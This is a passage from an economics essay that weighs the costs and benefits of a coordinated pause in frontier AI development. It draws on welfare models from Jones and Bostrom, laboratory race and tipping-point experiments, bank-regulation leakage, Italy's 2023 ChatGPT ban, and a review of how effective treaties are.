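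A better calculation allows for each further dollar given up hurting more than the last. Jones uses a standard formula for this, in which a number θ measures risk aversion, and sets θ at 2. A year of life then brings satisfaction of ū − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. His value of life equals 180 years of consumption. Over 40 years that makes each year of life worth 4.5 times what a person consumes in it, so ū is 5.5. If a rule raises the chance of survival from S₀ to S₁, the largest share w of consumption that a person would give up for it solves

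S₁ × (5.5 − 1/(1 − w)) = S₀ × 4.5.

Compared with the leader's pause alone, which leaves a 29% risk, a joint pause in Gan's simulation lowers the risk by another 2 points if it lasts 12 months and by 27 if it lasts 36. If those catastrophes would kill everyone, the 2-point gain from coordination is worth 11% of consumption for life, and the 27-point gain 55%. The second gain is more than 13 times as large in points but only five times as large in consumption. (For the small gain, simple multiplication gives 9%. The formula gives slightly more because people pay only in the futures in which they are alive.)

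### How much danger growth can justify

The same formula shows how much risk a society might accept for AI's benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones supposed that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone, and calculated how much of that risk people should tolerate. The tolerable risk depends heavily on risk aversion, and is much higher if AI lowers mortality as well as raising incomes.

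A simplified version with invented benefits shows why. It assumes that AI would immediately and permanently multiply consumption by ten, but with some chance of killing everyone first. The table gives the highest such chance worth accepting for a person with 40 years to live and the value of life given above.

| Risk aversion θ | AI only raises consumption | AI also doubles remaining life |
|---|---|---|
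| 1 | 34% | 67% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 10% | 55% |

At θ = 2, even unlimited wealth could raise satisfaction only from 4.5 to 5.5 a year, so no amount of growth justifies a risk above 18%. Extra years of life don't lose value in the same way, because a person can enjoy each one at full satisfaction. Much of the economic case against delay therefore depends on medical advances rather than higher income.

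The world would get richer even without advanced AI. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The A.I. Dilemma* to include this growth and found that it weakens the case for accepting high risks. Any estimate of what a pause costs should likewise count only the growth that AI would have added as a loss.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones's 2025 paper takes it as given that society will build AI, and works out how much it should spend on making it safer. A one-time risk of extinction, δ, arrives after about ten years, and spending in the meantime lowers it. If s is the best share of GDP to spend, then

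s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where η is the percentage fall in the risk from 1% more spending, and V is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

In the full model, which assumes diminishing returns to spending, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the draws, usually because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. He compares these amounts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to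 a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In the published chapter, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considered, though he told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't name the exact figure.

These shares look too high for Jones's own inputs. In his baseline, spending a year's GDP removes 0.25 percentage points of risk. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, while a year's GDP is $85,000 per person. In the March 2025 draft, Jones appears to compare the effect of ten years of spending with the cost of one. With all ten years of cost included, the same equations would justify no spending against a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP a year against a 5% risk, and 15.8% against a 10% risk. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, so heavy spending may still be justified,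 but only for people who think the risk is about that large.

Jones's model has a single decision-maker, so it can't estimate the gain from coordination. It also puts a value on safety work that leaves AI's arrival date unchanged, whereas a pause would delay AI's benefits.

### What delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the strongest case that the harm from delay is large. About 170,000 people die every day, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he expects a safe superintelligence to prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

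His simplest calculation counts only the years that people alive today can expect to live. They would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below 97%. The threshold depends on how much AI would extend life, and would fall to 33% if AI added only 20 years to the 40.

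Bostrom also studied how long to delay the launch while safety research lowers the risk, since few governments face a choice between now and never. In his basic model, 2.5% of the population dies each year before the launch. If the current risk is 29%, waiting another year loses 2.5% of the 71% chance of success, less a small credit for the year lived meanwhile, so the wait is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 1.7 percentage points. Waiting makes most sense when the risk is high and safety research makes steady but slow progress. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and even a long wait achieves little if progress is very slow.

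The constant death rate of 2.5% a year overstates the harm from a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about half a percentage point, although the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

Discounting the future generally lengthens the best delay in Bostrom's models, because centuries of extra life then count for less. The effect reverses if life after superintelligence would be far better than life now. He also finds that the old, the sick and the poor should usually want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Countries differ in these respects, so they could disagree about the best length of a joint pause even if they agreed on the danger.

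Bostrom's framework leaves out people who aren't yet born, for whom extinction would be a far greater loss than a few years' delay. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that an overall judgment would have to include other important factors. A reader in the online discussion pointed out that ordinary people also care about their children's happiness and about the world not ending. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström went further, describing the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His objection is fair when applied to the 97% figure, which almost no one should use to set policy. But people would die during a delay, and an estimate that leaves out those deaths is too favourable to a pause. A wider moral view can also allow some risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*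 found that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more.

### Delay as time to learn

Waiting is worth more if people learn something from it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that spreads through many sectors while society finds out how dangerous it is. In the model, the best path is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, because waiting sacrifices only today's benefits, while the knowledge gained protects against much larger damage later.

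Companies that bear only part of the damage they cause choose the wrong pace. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but generally isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the two economists tentatively favoured a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors. They modelled one society, but a country that ignores harm to foreigners has a similar reason to go too fast.

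Bostrom agrees that learning matters but expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI (AI with general human-level abilities) exists, when researchers can study the real system. He advises developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. If Bostrom is right about the timing, as the AI Futures Project also argued, Gan's simulation overstates the value of an early pause and understates the value of a late one.

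### The two gains after the cost of delay

In Gan's simulation, a joint pause as long as the one the leader would have taken alone produces the 2-point gain without delaying the leader's AI any further. The 36-month joint pause produces the 27-point gain but delays the leader's AI by about another 17 months. In Bostrom's basic model, measured in expected years of life, the 2-point gain justifies up to 14 months of extra delay and the 27-point gain about 13 years, far more than the 17 months.

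A calculation in dollars also has to include income. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would immediately raise consumption by half and halve the number of deaths. For someone with average American consumption, each year of delay would then cost $66,000, made up of $28,000 in lost consumption and $38,000 in extra risk of death, using the world's current death rate and a value of $10 million per life.

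The benefit is the fall in catastrophe probability multiplied by $10 million and by a weight. The weight is the chance that the simulation is right times the share of people that the catastrophe would kill. This assumes no gain if the simulation is wrong. Someone who gives the simulation a 20% chance of being right and expects the catastrophe to kill half of humanity would use a weight of 10%. The table shows the net gain in thousands of dollars per person, before subtracting the cost of verification.

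| Gain from coordination | Weight | No extra delay | 17 months | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 100% | +200 | +106 | −130 | −460 |
| 2 points | 10% | +20 | −74 | −310 | −640 |
| 27 points | 100% | +2,700 | +2,606 | +2,370 | +2,040 |
| 27 points | 10% | +270 | +176 | −60 | −390 |
| 27 points | 1% | +27 | −67 | −303 | −633 |

At full weight, three years of extra delay cancel out the 2-point gain. At a weight of 10%, about four months cancel out the 2-point gain and about four years cancel out the 27-point gain. The full-weight figures for the 27-point gain are too high because nobody could pay $2.7 million. Under the formula for satisfaction, that gain is worth about $1.2 million, which would still outweigh 18 years of delay.

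One can also lower the simulation's starting risk instead of discounting the whole simulation. Suppose that a race between the two countries carries a 10% risk rather than 80%, and that each pause reduces the total hazard in the same proportion as before. Ten percent is the top of the range of survey medians that Gan cites. The gain from the 36-month joint pause then shrinks to about 2 percentage points, or $207,000 a person. Subtracting the cost of 17 months of extra delay leaves $113,000. The net gain reaches zero if the risk from a race is a little under 5%, or about 10% if the catastrophe would kill only half of humanity. Under these assumptions, the surveyed researchers' median estimates are very close to the risk at which a long joint pause stops being worthwhile.

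The calculation treats the benefits of AI as certain, which favours speed. A catastrophe would destroy those benefits, so if one is possible, a delay costs less than $66,000 a year. Doubts about the simulation may also apply to both the risk and the benefits. Someone who expects no catastrophe because they think AI will remain fairly weak should expect no medical revolution either, and would then lose little from a pause. The net figure is most clearly negative for people who think AI will soon be powerful enough to transform medicine and is very unlikely to escape control.

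## Laboratory experiments on races and shared disasters

Game theorists assume that players judge their payoffs correctly and choose what serves them best. If people are more careful than the theory predicts, countries acting separately will do better than the Nash outcome and coordination will add less, whereas it will add more if people are more reckless. Experimenters can test the assumption by having people play a simple race, or face a shared danger, for real money.

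### The model behind the race experiment

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race of W rounds for a prize B. A safe player moves at speed 1. An unsafe player moves at speed s and finishes in W/s rounds, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything. Two players who finish together split the prize. Players also earn some income each round from selling products, but in a short race this income is negligible next to the prize.

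If both players are safe, each gets half the prize after W rounds, or B/(2W) per round. If both are unsafe, each gets half the prize after only W/s rounds, provided there is no setback, which is (1 − p)sB/(2W) per round. The players are better off when both are safe if

1 > (1 − p)s, or p > 1 − 1/s.

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, this threshold is 33%.

Players in this model copy whoever earns more rather than calculating their best move. Suppose a player is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe player gets half the prize against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. The unsafe player also moves s times as fast, but risks a setback with probability p. Safety therefore spreads only if 1 > 3s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% when s is 1.5.

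When the risk is between 33% and 78%, players end up unsafe although they would all be better off safe. A joint rule requiring safety would raise their payoffs by 25% of the safe payoff at a risk of 50%, and by 55% at a risk of 70%. The rule would add nothing above 78%, because safety spreads without it, and would make players worse off below 33%. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94%, since one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from the rest.

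The 33% threshold depends on the model averaging payoffs per round, which makes a prize that arrives sooner count for more. If society valued the prize equally whenever it came, safety would be better at any level of risk. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a setback hurts the safe rival too, and the short-race thresholds didn't change. But in the model, a safe player with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose, whereas a country that stayed out of a race would still have its population and economy to lose.

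In a long race, income from products matters more than the prize, and players can be too careful. With Han and colleagues' example numbers and no monitoring, players who start safe and then copy their rival drive out unsafe ones once the risk of a setback is above 25%, but safety benefits the group only above 50%. Between those two levels, a rule requiring safety would keep the group worse off than if everyone were unsafe. This supports the view that the progress lost through coordination can outweigh the harm it prevents, at least if setbacks harm only the developers.

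### What people did in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an online test of a similar race. Han worked on both studies, which the Future of Life Institute helped fund. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Their average age was about 28, and 44% came from South Africa.

Each participant played a technology company racing against one other company. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. A round paid each player 1 point if both chose safe development and 2 points if both chose unsafe development. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 points and the safe player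 got 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. The winner, but not the loser, then risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The predictions follow from the expected earnings of players who never change their approach. Two safe players get 59 points each (50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds), and two unsafe players each get 68(1 − p), where p is the maximum risk. An unsafe player facing a safe one gets 121.6(1 − p), and the safe one gets 5.4. A player therefore earns more by being unsafe against a safe rival if p is below 0.515, and against an unsafe rival if p is below 0.921. Below 0.515, both will be unsafe. Between 0.515 and 0.921 there are two equilibria, both safe or both unsafe,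 as in a trust game. Above 0.921, both will be safe.

These thresholds change if players can react to each other. Always being safe is never stable, because a player who is unsafe once and then copies a safe rival wins by half a step at little risk. Fernández Domingos and Han found that at a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium among the four strategies they compared was to start safe and then copy the rival, which would keep two such players safe throughout.

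People responded to the risk much less than this. The table shows how often they chose unsafe development from the second round on, and what that implies for earnings per player. The last two columns are rough calculations that assume both players chose unsafe development at the average rate. They probably understate the gain slightly, because winners chose it more often than losers.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Points if both always unsafe | Points if both always safe | Points at the observed rate | Gain from a rule of always being safe |
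|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 | 59 | 61 | −2 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 | 59 | 45 | 14 |
| 90% | 56% | 7 | 59 | 35 | 24 |

Players were more careful than the theory predicts at 10% risk and far less careful at 90%. In the two riskier versions, players without any agreement earned more than a pair that was always unsafe, so a joint rule would add less than the full gap between the worst and best outcomes. But in the riskiest version, a rule would still have raised earnings by about two thirds, even though reactive players should have made it unnecessary.

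Fernández Domingos and Han registered only the comparison between 60% and 90% risk in advance, and it showed no effect (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations). Players at 10% were unsafe more often than those at 60%, by 0.34 standard deviations. But the researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% at 60%. Once they controlled for nationality and the course of the race, the level of risk had no significant effect. Players' taste for gambling, measured beforehand, didn't predict unsafe play either.

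Players reacted more to each other. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one, enough to raise a 45% chance to 66%. But in the preregistered analysis, which accounts for each pair's general level of unsafe play, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

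The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker still. When both players had just played safely, each additional step behind was associated with 1.34 times the odds of unsafe play (p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first choice, the odds ratio was 1.27 and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). By contrast, among players who had just played unsafely, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to do so again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and warn against interpreting them as causal.

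The researchers nevertheless suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure. That may be right, but all participants faced the same level of competition, so the experiment can't show how much difference reducing it would make. The participants also couldn't talk to each other or make commitments. The researchers propose adding monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown to later experiments, which would come closer to measuring the effect of an agreement.

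### A disaster that everyone shares

In the race experiment, the loser was safe from the setback, but a loss of control over AI might harm everyone. Experiments on climate negotiations provide better evidence for that situation. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 German students play a game in groups of ten. The instructions didn't mention the climate, so the results apply to any danger with a tipping point.

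Each student had €11 to spend on units of contribution to a joint project. The first ten units cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each, and every unit paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group contributed too little, each student lost €15 from a separate €20 that they couldn't spend. Before deciding how much to contribute, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

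Some groups knew they needed 150 units. Others knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. In two further versions, the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20.

| What the group knew | Average proposal for the group | Average contribution by the group | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
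| Loss only | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation broke down when students were uncertain about the threshold at which disaster would begin, even though those groups proposed higher targets. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not reduce cooperation. Of the students who knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, compared with 18% of those who knew only the size of the loss.

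With a known threshold, a student who holds back makes everyone, including himself, lose €15. With an uncertain one, an extra €1 unit above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each student, or €0.20 with the direct payment, so no student gains by buying the unit, even though the group gains €2. If all ten contributed everything, each would end with €10, compared with a loss of €4 if nobody contributed. When Barrett and Dannenberg's students knew the loss but not the threshold, their contributions can have achieved at most about a quarter of that €14 improvement. An enforced joint rule could have added the rest, more than €10 a person.

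The same arithmetic shows how precise the warning has to be. If the possible thresholds cover a range of R units, an extra unit is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to the student who buys it, which exceeds its €1 cost only if R is below about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested different ranges and found that behaviour changed sharply around such a dividing line. When the range was 145 to 155, 40% of groups avoided disaster, but none did when it was 140 to 160 or wider.

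Governments don't know at what capability AI becomes dangerous, and nothing suggests that they could soon narrow it down this far. They don't know the probabilities either. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some experiments found that groups did worse when the probabilities were also unknown, while others found no significant difference. If governments named the capability thresholds that the September 2026 call left open, countries could at least see who was complying. But if countries doubted that the danger began at those thresholds, fear of the disaster alone would probably not make them comply.

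A serious incident might reveal more about the danger. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested the effect of learning more partway through, with 240 people at an Australian university. Groups of six contributed over ten rounds towards an unknown threshold between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some learnt that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Only the more precise warning encouraged cooperation, and it didn't do so reliably. The paper also cites evidence that an uncertain threshold is better than none, so talking about a danger point may still help a little.

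An experiment with ten equal players may be a poor guide to an agreement between the United States and China. If two players shared the whole group's benefits and losses, the extra unit would be worth €1 to the one who bought it, which is what it costs. Free-riding would then be a much smaller problem, as in the earlier treaty example.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties that don't rely on fear of the disaster, but use trade restrictions or technical standards that become more valuable to each country as others adopt them. A shipping treaty used such standards to reduce oil releases from tankers. Common tests for AI models might work the same way if passing them gave developers access to every member's market. But a country gains more from ignoring a limit on the pace of development when the others obey it.

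### From players to governments

The largest prize in the race experiment was £2, and the gain from always playing safe at the highest risk was about 50 pence. Someone who gambles with such sums for 20 minutes might be far more cautious with a country's survival, or more reckless if losing the race seemed as bad as the disaster. The experiments provide no evidence on which is more likely.

The participants differ from officials too. Of the 20 threshold experiments that Barrett and Dannenberg list, 19 used students. Officials have advisers, intelligence services and years to think, but they answer to voters, companies and armed forces that may want different things. Laboratory players also know the rules and the odds because the experimenter tells them, whereas governments disagree about both.

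Short games leave out much of what could make an agreement work. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment made one real decision about contributions, and nobody could punish a broken pledge, whereas states meet repeatedly and can impose sanctions or offer payments. In one way, the race experiment made cooperation easier than it is in the real world, because each player saw the other's choice after every round. Rival governments would have to pay for inspections to learn as much.

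## Econometric evidence from other rules and treaties

Econometricians estimate the effect of a policy by comparing people, firms or countries that it covered with similar ones that it did not. They can't yet do this for frontier AI because there is no joint rule to study. Even if the United States and China adopted one, its effect would be hard to estimate. A lower risk of catastrophe would also benefit countries outside the agreement, so comparing members with non-members would miss much of the gain. Researchers would also need to count something more frequent than catastrophes, such as reported incidents.

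Some parts of the question can be studied in other fields. Economists have measured how much of a regulated activity moves to where the rule doesn't apply, the losses from a sudden ban on an AI product, and whether treaties change what countries do. Legal scholars have examined when companies adopt a foreign rule without a treaty. The banks, programmers and governments in these studies had more at stake than laboratory players with a £2 prize, although none of them was deciding how fast to build a dangerous technology.

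### How much lending escaped British bank rules

Regulators require banks to fund a minimum share of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses but costs more than borrowed money. A higher minimum makes lending more expensive, so a bank may lend less. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) covers Britain from 1998 to 2007, when the Financial Services Authority set a separate minimum for each bank. The minimums ranged from 8% to 23%, and the authority changed them 132 times.

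These rules covered 104 banks, including the British subsidiaries of foreign banks. They did not cover 173 foreign branches, which answered to regulators in their home countries and usually faced a minimum of 8%. A company that couldn't get a loan from a bank under these rules might therefore get one from a foreign branch in the same city.

The difficulty in such a study is that a regulator may tighten the rules on a bank because its loans are going bad, and such a bank would lend less anyway. Aiyar and colleagues argue that the authority didn't work this way. Its supervisors concentrated on how banks were organised and how they reported, and an inquiry into the collapse of Northern Rock found that supervisors weren't required to include any developed financial analysis in their reviews. Short-term changes in loan losses explain only about 1% of the variation in the minimums. To allow for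 changes in the demand for loans, the researchers used employment growth in the industries that each bank lent to.

Regulated banks cut their lending when their minimum capital requirements rose. Foreign branches lent more when regulated banks in a comparable group faced higher requirements, which offset about a third of the cut. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) concluded in a companion study, *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*, that regulators would need international cooperation to prevent this offset.

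If AI development leaked at the same rate, a unilateral rule that removed nine units of dangerous activity at home would remove only six worldwide. Leakage also gives governments less reason to regulate. In the earlier two-country example without rivalry, a country that expects to lose a third of the benefit of each unit of strictness sets its strictness at two thirds of h/c. If both countries do this, the gain from coordination rises from h²/c to about 1.8h²/c, assuming that nothing leaks once their rules match.

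Leakage for AI could be higher or lower than a third. Aiyar and colleagues measured only lending by branches inside Britain, and expected loans from abroad to matter less because lenders need local knowledge of their borrowers. An AI company can serve customers from another continent, which suggests more leakage. But 173 branches were already operating, while very few companies can train a frontier model, which suggests less. Work that moves may also become more dangerous. In Gan's simulation, the follower knows less about safety than the leader, so a project that moved from leader to follower would carry more risk.

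A joint rule might not recover everything that leaks. If the British rules had also covered the branches, some of the borrowers who switched would probably have paid the higher price and borrowed anyway.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The ban was meant to protect privacy rather than prevent catastrophe, but it let economists study what happened when a democratic government abruptly cut off a leading AI product. They compared Italy with neighbouring countries that kept access, using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

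Less than three weeks into the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that Italian developers' output had fallen by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. That figure came from a single measure, the chance that a programmer with an organisational affiliation published a finished version of some software on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from its normal level of about 2.4%. Broader measures of output showed no significant change. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day, and use of a harder-to-block version of the anonymity network Tor was about 9% higher that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that developers had lost time looking for a way around the ban.

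Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this result in their next version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 users for four working days before the ban and four after it began, and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Italians did become about a third less likely to close a reported problem on a given day. But less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their work. One possible reason is that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's errors without noticing them.

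Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They tracked 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over four months and found that productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of developers with the newest accounts, and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced developers showed no significant change.

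Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short period that the 2024 paper covered. But they report similar losses in the first week of the ban alone, which doesn't fit this explanation very well. The two teams also compared Italy with different countries, defined beginners differently, and used different measures of output. Any of these choices might explain the disagreement, so even the direction of the effect on beginners remains unsettled.

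Circumvention makes the estimates too small. If a third of Italian developers had kept access through a VPN (an invented share), an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of 9.6% among those who lost it. Developers could also have switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban didn't affect. Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses in projects whether or not Copilot fully supported their programming languages, so large-scale switching seems unlikely.

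The ban seems to have reduced one profession's output by between nothing and several percent for a month, which is some evidence on the cost of a unilateral rule. It doesn't show what a pause would cost, because a pause would delay future models and leave people with the tools they already use, and because the chatbot of early 2023 was much less useful to programmers than current systems are. The ban also doesn't help to value safety, since nobody claims that it prevented a disaster. It does suggest that governments should expect more evasion when they regulate users than when they regulate developers, because a programmer can get around a national block in minutes with a VPN, which a developer can't use to hide a data centre.

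### Rules that spread without a treaty

A company that has to satisfy one country's regulator may find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere than to make a special version for that country. The rule then spreads without any agreement between governments. Legal scholars call this the Brussels Effect, because the European Union's market is large enough to produce it. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

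A treaty adds less if a good rule has already spread. Suppose, in the two-country example without rivalry, that A's market is so valuable that all of B's developers follow A's rule. A then chooses the strictness for both countries. It benefits from the safety of both countries' developers but bears only the burden on its own, so it picks 2h/c, the best joint rule, and a treaty would add nothing. If only half of B's developers follow A's rule, A chooses 1.5h/c and a treaty would add about 0.44, compared with 1 when the rule doesn't spread at all.

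This example makes the EU's position look better than it is, because it gives A half of the developers, while most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A regulator that bears little of the burden could choose a rule stricter than the best joint one, and companies might respond by leaving. According to Lancieri and colleagues, Meta and Apple had delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Europeans then lose the product, but the developer can keep building the model, so any worldwide danger from building it remains.

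The same problem limits the EU's AI Act. The Act applies when a company places a model on the European market, so it doesn't cover military systems or Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe. Much of the danger in Gan's simulations arises before anyone would need to sell the model. The Act could therefore spread good practice in testing and reporting while doing little to slow a race. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models date only from August 2026, which leaves very little time for its effects abroad to show.

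The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, and Brazil and other countries have since passed laws that resemble it. But enforcement can lag behind adoption. Lancieri and colleagues argue that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator, so that it served their interests instead of enforcing the regulation. Italy's authority, by contrast, cited the regulation when it investigated OpenAI and got a response within weeks. Counting the countries with similar laws would miss this difference in enforcement and so overstate how far the regulation has substituted for a treaty.

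Lancieri and colleagues describe AI regulation as a game. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, and the government then decides whether to pursue the evaders, who may leave the market. When many countries play at once, the game can end in four ways. The last column of the table shows what each outcome would mean for the gain from coordination.

| Outcome | When it arises | What a treaty could still add |
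|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Complying with different rules is fairly cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Less leakage and more protection from risks that cross borders |
| Harmonisation | Differences become so costly that governments align their rules, as they have partly done for company mergers | Little, if the common rule is a good one |
| Unilateral imposition | Companies adopt one large market's rule everywhere | Little for products sold in that market, much for models kept out of it |
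| Fragmentation | Countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost, and companies build separate products or leave | The most, but governments are least willing to agree |

Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, sees a trade-off behind these outcomes. Companies can exploit the laxest rules if governments accept differences, but strict national control costs everyone the savings of a world market. Lancieri suggests that countries with similar interests may harmonise their rules by forming clubs. The governments that signed the Paris declaration in November 2026 look a little like such a club, though they have made no binding rule.

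Lancieri and colleagues thought that neither a global regime nor a Brussels Effect was likely for AI in the short to medium term, because governments see the technology as a matter of security and industrial power. They expected fragmentation, with cooperation where it serves governments' interests. That still seems to describe relations between the United States and China reasonably well. Their analysis rests on historical examples and gives no probabilities, so it can't be used to weight the four outcomes in an estimate. They also warned that harmonisation doesn't guarantee safety, because companies may persuade many governments to adopt the same weak rule. That would reduce paperwork but improve safety very little, if at all.

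### What treaties have achieved

A joint rule delivers its calculated gain only if the treaty behind it changes what countries do. Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, led a ten-year review of the evidence, published in 2022. He wrote for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. The team pooled the results of the 82 better studies. A protocol published in advance, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had announced comparisons by policy field, enforcement and study design, so the researchers did not pick these comparisons after seeing the results.

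*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a review by Poirier and Hoffman, found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. It found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Some results were perverse. For example, studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with less.

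The review does not fully support the title of that summary. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may have shown no effect because nobody had studied them rigorously enough. There are more than 250,000 treaties, and 224 studies can cover only a few. Security treaties are especially hard to evaluate when they aim to prevent something rare, such as a nuclear war, and an AI treaty would be hard to evaluate for the same reason.

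The review also doesn't measure how much treaties are worth. To combine studies of child labour with studies of trade, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is usually the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A treaty that raised trade by 1%, with a standard error of 0.2%, would score 5, while one that cut pollution by 20%, with a standard error of 10%, would score 2. A high score shows that an effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but a small effect in a large dataset can easily outscore a big one. The strong result for trade and finance is therefore not evidence that those treaties produced larger gains than others.

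Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing body, was the only feature within the negotiators' control that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. This is discouraging for the commitments that governments and companies made in 2026, which consist largely of evaluation, disclosure and dialogue. But the finding comes from comparing different treaties, and those with sanctions may differ from the rest in many other ways. For example, governments might accept sanctions only where they already intend to comply.

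Transparency could still be essential to an agreement between two rivals who watch each other and respond to breaches, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But it might well achieve nothing if no one is prepared to act on the information, as the review suggests.

Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also tended to have more effect, and a co-author of the review told Nautilus that fewer than about five countries seemed to work better than hundreds. Small groups may be more like-minded, or may water down the text less to satisfy everyone. Either explanation would favour a deal between the few countries that host frontier developers over a worldwide convention. That also fits Barrett's theory of participation. However, the review included only treaties among more than two countries, so its evidence does not cover an agreement between the United States and China alone, the case considered in most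 of the AI models.

An AI agreement would be more like the trade treaties that worked if developers gained access to members' markets by passing common tests. An agreement to limit the pace of development would be more like arms control, where the review found no measurable effect.

### Countries that would have complied anyway

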